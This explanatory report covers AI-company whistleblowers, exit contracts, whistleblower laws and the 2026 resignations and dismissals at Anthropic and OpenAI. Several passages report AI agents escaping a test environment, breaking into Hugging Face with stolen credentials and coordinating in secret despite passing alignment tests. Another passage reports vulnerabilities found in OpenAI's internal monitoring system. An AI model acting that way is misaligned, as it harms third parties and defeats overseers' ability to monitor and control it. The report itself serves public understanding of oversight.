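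The comment spread on X. On 17 May, the day Leike posted his criticisms, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign contracts that barred them for life from criticising the company or saying that the contracts existed. People who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose shares they had already earned. Piper later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication.

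Altman wrote on X the next day that OpenAI would not take back anyone's vested shares. He apologised and said he had not known that the contracts allowed it. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the provisions. Less than two weeks after Kokotajlo's comment, OpenAI told current and former staff in a memo that it had never cancelled vested shares and would not do so, whether or not people had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit contracts and to release former employees from existing ones, unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

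OpenAI had apparently used such terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites. The contracts forbade those who signed from revealing the terms, and for about seven years no former employee publicly exposed them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought that everyone had signed until Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, but he could reveal the exit terms because he had not accepted them.

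Kokotajlo did not win the concession alone. Vox had documents and other sources, and Piper has not confirmed that his comment prompted her reporting. Leike's resignation the same week added to the pressure on OpenAI. But the company sent its first response to Kokotajlo, and its promises directly addressed what he and Vox had revealed. OpenAI also gave up little by conceding, because once the contracts were public, enforcing them would have brought more bad publicity than most former employees could have caused by speaking.

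The effect spread to Anthropic. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the company had been removing similar terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. However, AIWI found that only five former OpenAI employees had publicly said that OpenAI had released them from such terms. Others may have been released and seen no reason to announce it.

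### What the 13 signatories asked for

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI researcher, organised an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda, who still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The letter said that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. It made four demands of AI companies.

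The first was to stop using or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, credit the letter with the removal of OpenAI's clauses, but OpenAI had conceded most of this in the May memo, before the letter appeared in June. In January 2026 an index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave only Anthropic full marks for stating that its agreements cannot prevent safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, and Meta and xAI scored zero.

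The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline that April, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns, which says staff may report to government agencies. However, no company has set up the full route the letter described, and AIWI found it unclear how independent OpenAI's process is from its executives and lawyers.

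The third demand, a culture of open criticism, is difficult to check from outside. AIWI cites reports from February 2026 that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news articles with internal messages and documents to identify employees with access to leaked information. A company can reasonably look for people who leak trade secrets, but the same tool would also find someone who leaked information about a safety problem.

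Nobody has met the last demand, that companies not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. This would have protected such leaks to the press. In response to the letter, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They said the company's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get permission before telling federal authorities anything confidential. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency. Wilson and colleagues point out that this route was indirect, because staff worried about dangerous AI had to present their concerns as a complaint about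 misleading investors. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint.

### What the laws now cover

California already protected employees who reported a breach of the law. SB 53, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the governor signed in September 2025, extended this protection. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a proposal. In the European Union, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since August 2026.

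| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | All employees for breaches of law; only staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents for lawful dangers | Current and former employees; a 2026 version adds contractors | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and directors, plus colleagues and relatives at risk of retaliation |
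| For reporting what | Breaches of law, including SB 53 itself, and dangers arising from a "catastrophic risk" | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and "substantial and specific" dangers to the public or national security | Breaches of the AI Act and certain other EU laws |
| To whom | Managers, the state attorney general or a federal authority; for breaches of law, any government agency | Federal officials, Congress or someone inside the company | The company or a public authority; the public in some cases |
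| Main gaps | Contractors, smaller dangers, the press | The press, highly speculative dangers | Dangers that break no EU rule |

SB 53 works mainly by turning some safety promises into legal duties. A large AI developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about these risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken one of these rules can report it. In 2024, an employee who saw OpenAI ignore its published safety plan might have had no breach of law to report.

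The protection for reporting dangers that break no law is narrower. It covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and nobody yet knows whether courts will take that to mean a small safety team or everyone who works on security. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count, however large.

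The law requires reasonable cause to believe there is a danger, not proof. San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it reads the law as giving almost no protection before harm occurs, as does the critic it quotes, who says whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball". But an engineer would still find it hard to judge whether a new kind of failure might cost $1 billion or only half that, and could lose their job by guessing wrong.

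Legislators narrowed Wiener's bill in the last weeks before it passed, and the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations. Contractors often test models for dangerous behaviour, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to find it.

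Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell the board about reports every quarter. This meets part of the Right to Warn letter's second demand. An employee who faces retaliation can sue, and the law shifts some of the burden of proof to the employer. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

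The federal bill would close the largest gap. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its new model can be tricked into carrying out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misstates the results. Under SB 53, the danger would be too small to report, and an employee would be protected only if the company's conduct broke one of the law's other rules, for example by departing from its published plan. The federal bill would protect a report to the government about the danger itself. It would also void any contract term that waived these rights and let whistleblowers who suffered retaliation sue for double back pay.

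Even under a good law, whistleblowers can wait years for help. Federal officials took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint by Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, according to Wilson and colleagues, who recommend letting whistleblowers go to court if officials have not decided their complaint within 180 days.

The EU protects the widest range of people and is the only one of the three to protect some disclosures to the press. Someone may go public if the authorities fail to act on a report in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The rules cover only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger may be a breach. Most staff of the leading companies work in the United States, and it is less certain how far the rules help an engineer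 there with an American contract.

### The federal bill in late 2026

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. By June 2026 the Senate had only referred it to a committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment the bill's best chance of a vote. There is no sign that either version had become law by early December.

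The bill has broad support but does not seem to be anyone's first priority. In September a coalition of advocacy groups, including ARI, wrote to Senate leaders about AI safety and said whistleblower protection deserved attention, but left it out of their minimum demands (ARI, 2026). A separate House draft in June included its own whistleblower protections, along with a three-year override of state AI laws (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). By December Congress had three stronger proposals for regulating the most capable models. None of them would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), so SB 53 is somewhat safer.

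### Did Kokotajlo's refusal produce these laws?

AIWI's case study says the affair influenced both SB 53 and the federal bill, but its summary of the same case calls the direct link to policy "unknown". The evidence of influence differs from law to law.

The case that Kokotajlo's refusal made a difference is strongest for the federal bill. When Sen. Chuck Grassley introduced it, he gave AI companies' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. He had written to Altman about those agreements in August 2024, and the bill's clause cancelling such terms addresses the problem that Kokotajlo and Vox exposed. But Grassley had championed whistleblowers since the 1980s and might have taken up AI anyway. By the time he wrote to Altman, other people had also published the contracts, signed the letter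 and gone to the SEC. Kokotajlo's refusal probably made the bill happen sooner and shaped one of its main clauses.

The connection with California's SB 53 is weaker. Wiener introduced an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, two months before Kokotajlo announced his resignation. That bill came to include broader whistleblower protections than SB 53 has, but the governor vetoed it. He then commissioned an expert report, which mentioned the Right to Warn group's demands and recommended protecting whistleblowers. Wiener said he based SB 53 on the report. The signatories therefore had some influence, but Wiener was already trying to regulate AI companies. SB 53 does not address companies taking back shares, the threat Kokotajlo had faced.

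He had no part in the European rules. The directive dates from 2019. In March 2024, the month before he announced that he had left OpenAI, the European Parliament approved the AI Act, including the article that applies the directive to it.

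## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: Coxon's resignation and three dismissals

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts had 169 million views within five days. Anthropic's chief executive said he mostly agreed, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. On 1 October news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, who said they had been doing their jobs. Coxon clearly drew public attention to the danger. His effect on laws and company policy is much harder to establish, because AI agents had hacked another company that summer, and staff and executives were already asking for a slower pace.

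| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic |
| June | Anthropic proposes that the whole AI industry slow down together |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke out of tests; more than 1,300 AI company staff sign a letter on pacing |
| Late August | METR publishes its report on the OpenAI break-in |
| **8 September** | **Coxon resigns** |
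| 9–13 September | Senior Anthropic staff and the chief executive largely agree with him; members of Congress promise bills |
| 17 September | PBS reports six more incidents disclosed by OpenAI |
| 1 October | News breaks that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers |
| 5 October | Coxon testifies to the New York City Council |
| 30 November – 4 December | OpenAI and Anthropic publish ideas for limiting the pace of AI |

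### Warnings before September

Sharma was more senior than Coxon. He had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since it began in early 2025 and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. In a resignation letter full of poetry, he wrote that the world was "in peril". He also said his team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself said at Davos that AI was progressing too fast, and had called for regulation to make the leading companies slow down.

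In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Anthropic said that its models had also got into real computer systems without permission. The two announcements came about a week apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit contract, later testified that OpenAI's agents had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests. They had nonetheless coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out.

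Staff at several frontier AI companies responded that month with an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Lichtenberg (2026) reported more than 1,100 signatories in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and Nolan reported more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing.

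Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training while they investigated the incidents, partly in response to this letter. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), describes a smaller step, in which the companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. Either way, development continued. OpenAI told reporters that it began training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public model. It had also reorganised its safety work before Coxon's post, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

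OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By the time Coxon resigned, the public could already read about agents hacking a company and about insiders who wanted to slow down.

### What Coxon claimed and what he gave up

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he thought, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected every rival to be less careful.

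Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety research was inadequate for the pressure the researchers worked under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He was leaving the industry, and he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" before they started training a superintelligent model they did not understand.

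The day after the post, Coxon told *Scoop* (Mills 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His charge of irresponsibility was therefore about taking part in the race at all, not about breaking a particular rule or promise.

He gave up his Anthropic shares, which would have started to vest two months later. This made it hard to accuse him of talking up the company before its planned stock market listing, which investors expected to value it at up to $2 trillion. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, which his post criticised at least as harshly as Anthropic. He probably gave up less, relative to what he kept, than Kokotajlo had been ready to.

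Anthropic lost little labour when Coxon resigned, and his most likely replacement may have been an AI model. He later testified that towards the end he had been trying to "automate" himself, and that AI was nearly capable of doing his work.

Journalists who cover AI complained that Coxon had given the public nothing to act on. Forlini (2026) points out in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he didn't name a project to shut down, identify an executive who had ignored a warning, or propose a law. She quotes Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected "terrible policy" to result. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since he revealed no non-public information about its practices.

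The criticism describes the post fairly. The post gave the judgement of someone who had seen the work, and was closer to David Parnas's view of missile defence than to Mordechai Vanunu's photographs. But Parnas published essays whose reasoning other computer scientists could check, while Coxon published seven short posts. Asking for documents also assumes that the problem is misconduct. If every company keeps most of its promises and the race is still too dangerous, there may be no incriminating email to leak. Forlini thought the vagueness might help by making other employees feel free to speak without having to prove a case.

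### Agreement from inside Anthropic

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was "correct" and that staff really did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, who later left for METR, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

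These replies supported the claim about belief better than the claim about timing. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate ran until about 2036. A figure near 10% had also appeared before. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The beliefs of Anthropic's staff also can't show that the danger is as large as they think. They have seen unreleased models, but they also chose to work at a company founded on these worries.

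Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, and published a plan to keep building. Coxon had got more agreement from his employer than almost anyone described so far. Paddo concludes that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. They did disagree at least about whether the world is safer if Anthropic stays in the race, which nobody can settle by observation. Anthropic's leaders saw no alternative they could adopt alone, so Near and Miceli's model would have predicted that they would continue.

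A more cynical explanation for the agreement is that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that favours established companies. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report this charge in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, but found it hard to reconcile with months of conversations with dozens of employees, who seemed increasingly frightened. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan would also be an odd thing to tell investors. The charge is least convincing against Coxon, but it is hard to disprove for a company as a whole, because executives can believe in the danger and still benefit from talking about it.

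### Why this resignation spread

Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter had about 1 million in its first two days. Coxon's posts passed 100 million views overnight. All three figures count every display of a post, so one person can account for several views.

Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to the audience. Data centres were not a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk. Pollsters found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said it was not a good thing to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Many Americans already distrusted the companies Coxon was criticising. Rank does not explain the difference, since Leike had jointly led OpenAI's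 best-known safety team and Hinton later won a Nobel Prize. Neither does the argument itself, which Lichtenberg notes was not new.

But someone who objects to a data centre because of the electricity bill has no particular reason to believe in human extinction. The July break-in seems to explain that belief better. It happened between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, and gave people an example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The quick replies from Hubinger and Marks probably helped too, since Anthropic could not easily dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled junior employee while its own alignment lead was saying he was right. Coxon also wrote bluntly, whereas readers found Sharma's letter cryptic.

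Luck may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start because an influential account happened to share a post early, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's huge audience is therefore no evidence that he was more right than Sharma, and a researcher who resigned tomorrow with the same words could not count on the same result. One viral resignation and a handful of others are too few to measure how much each of these causes contributed.

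### What Congress and New York did

Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). In Britain a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty.

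The proposals had little in common beyond their timing:

- Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems.
- Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan select committee on AI. Solender's sources thought this had a decent chance, though some members feared it would intrude on existing committees.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress.
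- Representative Nathaniel Moran, also a Republican, wanted AI to "flourish" and asked for deliberate, prudent policymaking.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which a decade of hearings had failed to do. But it also describes the push for a federal safety law as "reignited", so some of the work had presumably been done before. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the people making them. The Democrat still supported a select committee, mainly so that other committees' staff would not have to learn about AI.

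Republican leaders controlled both chambers and showed no urgency. The House had only four more working days before the November elections, and its speaker planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027, if they won. According to Hashim and colleagues, the strongest federal bills on the most capable models were still proposals in December. Three months is a short time for Congress, and the select committee could still be formed. So far the resignation has led to statements and drafts but no federal limit on AI development.

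The elections may matter more. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported on 10 November that the results favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Voters had several reasons to prefer these candidates, including electricity prices, and Coxon's post was at most one of many influences.

New York City acted faster. On 5 October the city council held its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022, to consider a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin. Coxon volunteered to testify, while Kokotajlo and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner appeared under subpoena, a power the council rarely uses. Coxon said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. He was also more specific than he had been on X, saying that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore"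 (Gioino 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). A regulator or outside auditor could check that claim, for instance by sampling code reviews.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. The hearing is the clearest case of an official body listening to Coxon himself. But a city has limited power over companies whose main laboratories are elsewhere, so even strict local rules would probably not change how they train models.

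### Separating Coxon from the rogue agents

View counts measure how far a message travelled, but they are weak evidence that people changed their minds. The polls Lichtenberg cites were taken before the post and asked about data centres. To measure a change, pollsters would have to ask similar samples an identically worded question before and after 8 September. Even a clear rise between August and October would not isolate Coxon's effect, because other events could also have affected opinion. The chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after his post, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report. By 17 September OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Only surveys taken a few days apart, one before the post and one after,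 could have separated its effect from most of these influences.

The better test of whether Coxon's resignation changed policy is whether the change had begun before he resigned, and whether the hacking incidents alone would have been reason enough for it.

| Change after 8 September | What came before | Could the incidents alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surge of attention to AI risk | Anxiety since July, and hostility to data centres since the spring | Not its timing or size |
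| Promises of bills in Congress | An existing push for a federal safety law | The content of some bills, but not the rush |
| New York City's hearing | The July incidents and the resignations of Kokotajlo and Turner | Perhaps the bills, but not Coxon's testimony |
| Plans for outside assessors at OpenAI | METR's investigation in the summer | Yes |
| Company proposals to limit the pace of AI | Anthropic's June proposal and the July staff letter | Yes |

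The last row concerns the changes that could matter most. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its co-founder Jared Kaplan released the company's scores and offered to work with OpenAI. He also warned that companies could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

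The idea for the measure came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had also signed the July letter asking for tools to pace AI. The approach therefore had support at the top of the company about six weeks before Coxon resigned. Coxon may have made it easier for executives to say such things in public, or more awkward for them to stay silent. Without him the proposals might have come later or sounded more cautious, but there is good reason to think they would have come anyway. In early December they were still only proposals, and neither company had to slow down because of them.

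In September, members of Congress began rushing to respond within a day of Coxon's post, and they referred to him by name. The Hugging Face disclosure nearly two months earlier and the staff letter about six weeks earlier had drawn no comparable response from politicians. The incidents gave members a reason to worry about AI, but his post is the best explanation for why they spoke up that week.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

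On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July 2025, the three had co-written a paper on detecting dangerous intentions by reading a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. They had warned that this method was imperfect and might stop working as models changed.

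OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October it said publicly that its investigation had found a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say what the information was or whom they had given it to.

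The researchers had published their own account the day before, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that working with outside safety organisations was part of their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details. He answered that "talking to METR" was his job, since OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

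On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the encrypted app Signal. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this kind of conversation but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026)). The company suspected the three of leaking model designs, which they denied, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). It was also nervous about security because police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

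Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something outside that permission, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Disappearing messages are consistent with either account, since they remove records a security team would want to check, but many careful people also use them to discuss sensitive subjects. The facts may also differ among the three employees. OpenAI described them as a group, but only some of them had reportedly set messages to disappear.

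An independent reviewer could probably settle much of this by comparing what they sent with the rules they had agreed to. OpenAI holds some of that evidence and has published none of it. It may have good reasons, if the messages describe unreleased models. Until someone outside the company examines the messages, neither OpenAI's denial nor Balesni's accusation deserves much confidence.

If the researchers shared information only with outside experts, they were not leaking to the press or the public and may not have been whistleblowing either. Korbak described normal work with an evaluator his employer had hired, and did not say he had bypassed his superiors. Staff who share information this way are in a weak legal position, because California's whistleblower law covers reports to managers and public authorities but does not mention private evaluators such as METR.

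### The feared chilling effect

The three researchers feared that how OpenAI had discussed their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had "chilled" a culture of open disagreement about safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports this concern. The concern could be justified even if OpenAI acted in good faith. Colleagues know that three people lost their jobs over contacts with outsiders, but OpenAI has not publicly explained which contacts were forbidden. Their safest response is to say less to everyone, including evaluators whom OpenAI wants them to help.

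Nobody has yet shown that this is happening. Employees who have become more cautious are unlikely to say so publicly, and OpenAI does not publish how many concerns its staff raise. A former Google employee thought that the company had made organising harder by closing internal mailing lists after the Maven protest. The comparison is only partial, because Google changed how all its staff could communicate, while OpenAI has so far dismissed three people.

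Evaluators depend heavily on what insiders tell them. From 21 July to 11 August, in a pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested a historical version of the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI inside the company and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed those affecting the system in use, but METR said it had not evaluated that claim. An employee who knew the fixes were incomplete would be the obvious person to tell METR, but might now hesitate to do so.

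OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. It had promised before the dismissals to let such assessors into the company, and the researchers had urged it to keep that promise. Formal contracts could partly make up for less informal contact, especially if they spell out what staff may share and let assessors talk to employees without managers present. But they could also replace open conversations with a list of company-approved questions. The effect of the dismissals on outside oversight will depend a good deal on the terms of the contracts.

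### David Robinson's departure

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. In *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

Outsiders rely on such reports to learn what tests a company has run on a model and what it found, so Robinson was better placed than most employees to see any gap between the reports and the work behind them. But Robinson's accusation that the culture was broken does not show that a particular report was wrong, and it is about as hard to check as Coxon's.

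Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI during the year, but their departures do not automatically support Robinson. One had been ill, and another wanted to start something new. Robinson, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, however, all worked on how OpenAI examines its own models or explains the results to other people. OpenAI can hire replacements for all four, but it will be harder for the replacements to persuade outsiders that they are free to report bad news.

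## What the cases have in common and how long the verdicts took

OpenAI's staff learned within five days whether they would get Sam Altman back, but good evidence on how far Fuchs and Hall sped up the Soviet bomb took about fifty years to emerge. In the table below, the nearest measurable effect is the first change that evidence connects to the act. The rival explanation is anything else that could account for that change or its absence. The hindsight lag is how long it took before the public could judge the nearest effect, which was often long before anyone could judge the act as a whole.

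| Case | Act | Aim | Nearest measurable effect | Strongest rival explanation | Main evidence public | Hindsight lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Silent resignation | Take no further part | No real delay to the bomb; moral authority later | He could have campaigned without resigning | 1985 | 41 years |
| Franck Report and Szilárd petition, 1945 | Internal dissent | A warning or demonstration first | None on the decision | Officials had all but decided | 1945 | Under two months |
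| Lobby for civilian control, 1945–46 | Open campaign | A civilian atomic agency | A second hearing, then a rival bill that became law | Truman's officials also disliked the first bill | 1946 | Under a year |
| Fuchs and Hall, 1940s | Defection, by spying | Share the bomb with Moscow | Soviet test perhaps one or two years earlier | Plutonium, not the design, set the date | 1990s | About 50 years |
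| Ellsberg, 1971 | Leaking | End the Vietnam War | Crimes by Nixon's aides that helped force him out | They might have spied on Democrats anyway | 1973–74 | Two to three years |
| Parnas, 1985 | Public resignation | Show that nobody could trust the software | Wider debate among computer scientists | Others were raising the same doubts | 1985 | Months |
| Pledge against SDI money, 1985–86 | Joint refusal | Slow the programme | Nearly 7,000 signatures, hardly any lost labour | Other researchers wanted the money | 1986 | About a year |
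| Woodruff, 1985 | Internal dissent, then quiet resignation | Correct claims about a laser | An audit for Congress | Congress was already asking questions | 1988 | Under three years |
| Vanunu, 1986 | Leaking | Debate in Israel | Higher foreign estimates of the arsenal | Most Israelis already believed in the bomb | 1986 | Weeks |
| Pasechnik, 1989 | Defection | Get out and tell Britain what he knew | A joint protest, then inspections | Gorbachev wanted good relations | 2002–10 | 13 to 21 years |
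| Mirzayanov, 1991–92 | Leaking | Expose new nerve agents | American questions in 1994; new treaty lists in 2019 | The Salisbury poisonings | 2018–19 | About 27 years |
| Alibek, 1992 | Defection | Leave a programme he no longer believed in | A full American picture of Biopreparat | Pasechnik had described part of it | 1999 | Seven years |
| Project Maven protest, 2018 | Internal dissent, about a dozen resignations | Keep Google out of warfare | Google let the contract end | Bad publicity over a small contract | 2018 | Months |
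| Dragonfly, 2018 | Leaking, internal dissent, public resignation | Stop a censored search engine | Engineers lost their data and work stopped | Political pressure | 2018–19 | Under a year |
| Anthropic's founders, 2020–21 | Joint resignation | Build AI their own way | A new frontier AI company and its safety policy | Governments also wanted such policies | 2023 | About three years |
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Threat of joint resignation | Bring back Altman | He returned | Microsoft's backing for him | 2023 | Days |
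| Leike, 2024 | Public resignation | More weight on safety | Perhaps a board safety committee | OpenAI may have planned it already | Not yet | Open |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Public resignation, unsigned exit contract | Freedom to criticise | OpenAI dropped its harshest terms | Vox had its own documents | 2024 | About two weeks |
| Right to Warn letter, 2024 | Open letter | Protection for staff who warn of risks | A mention in the expert report behind SB 53 | Legislators were already at work | 2025 | About a year |
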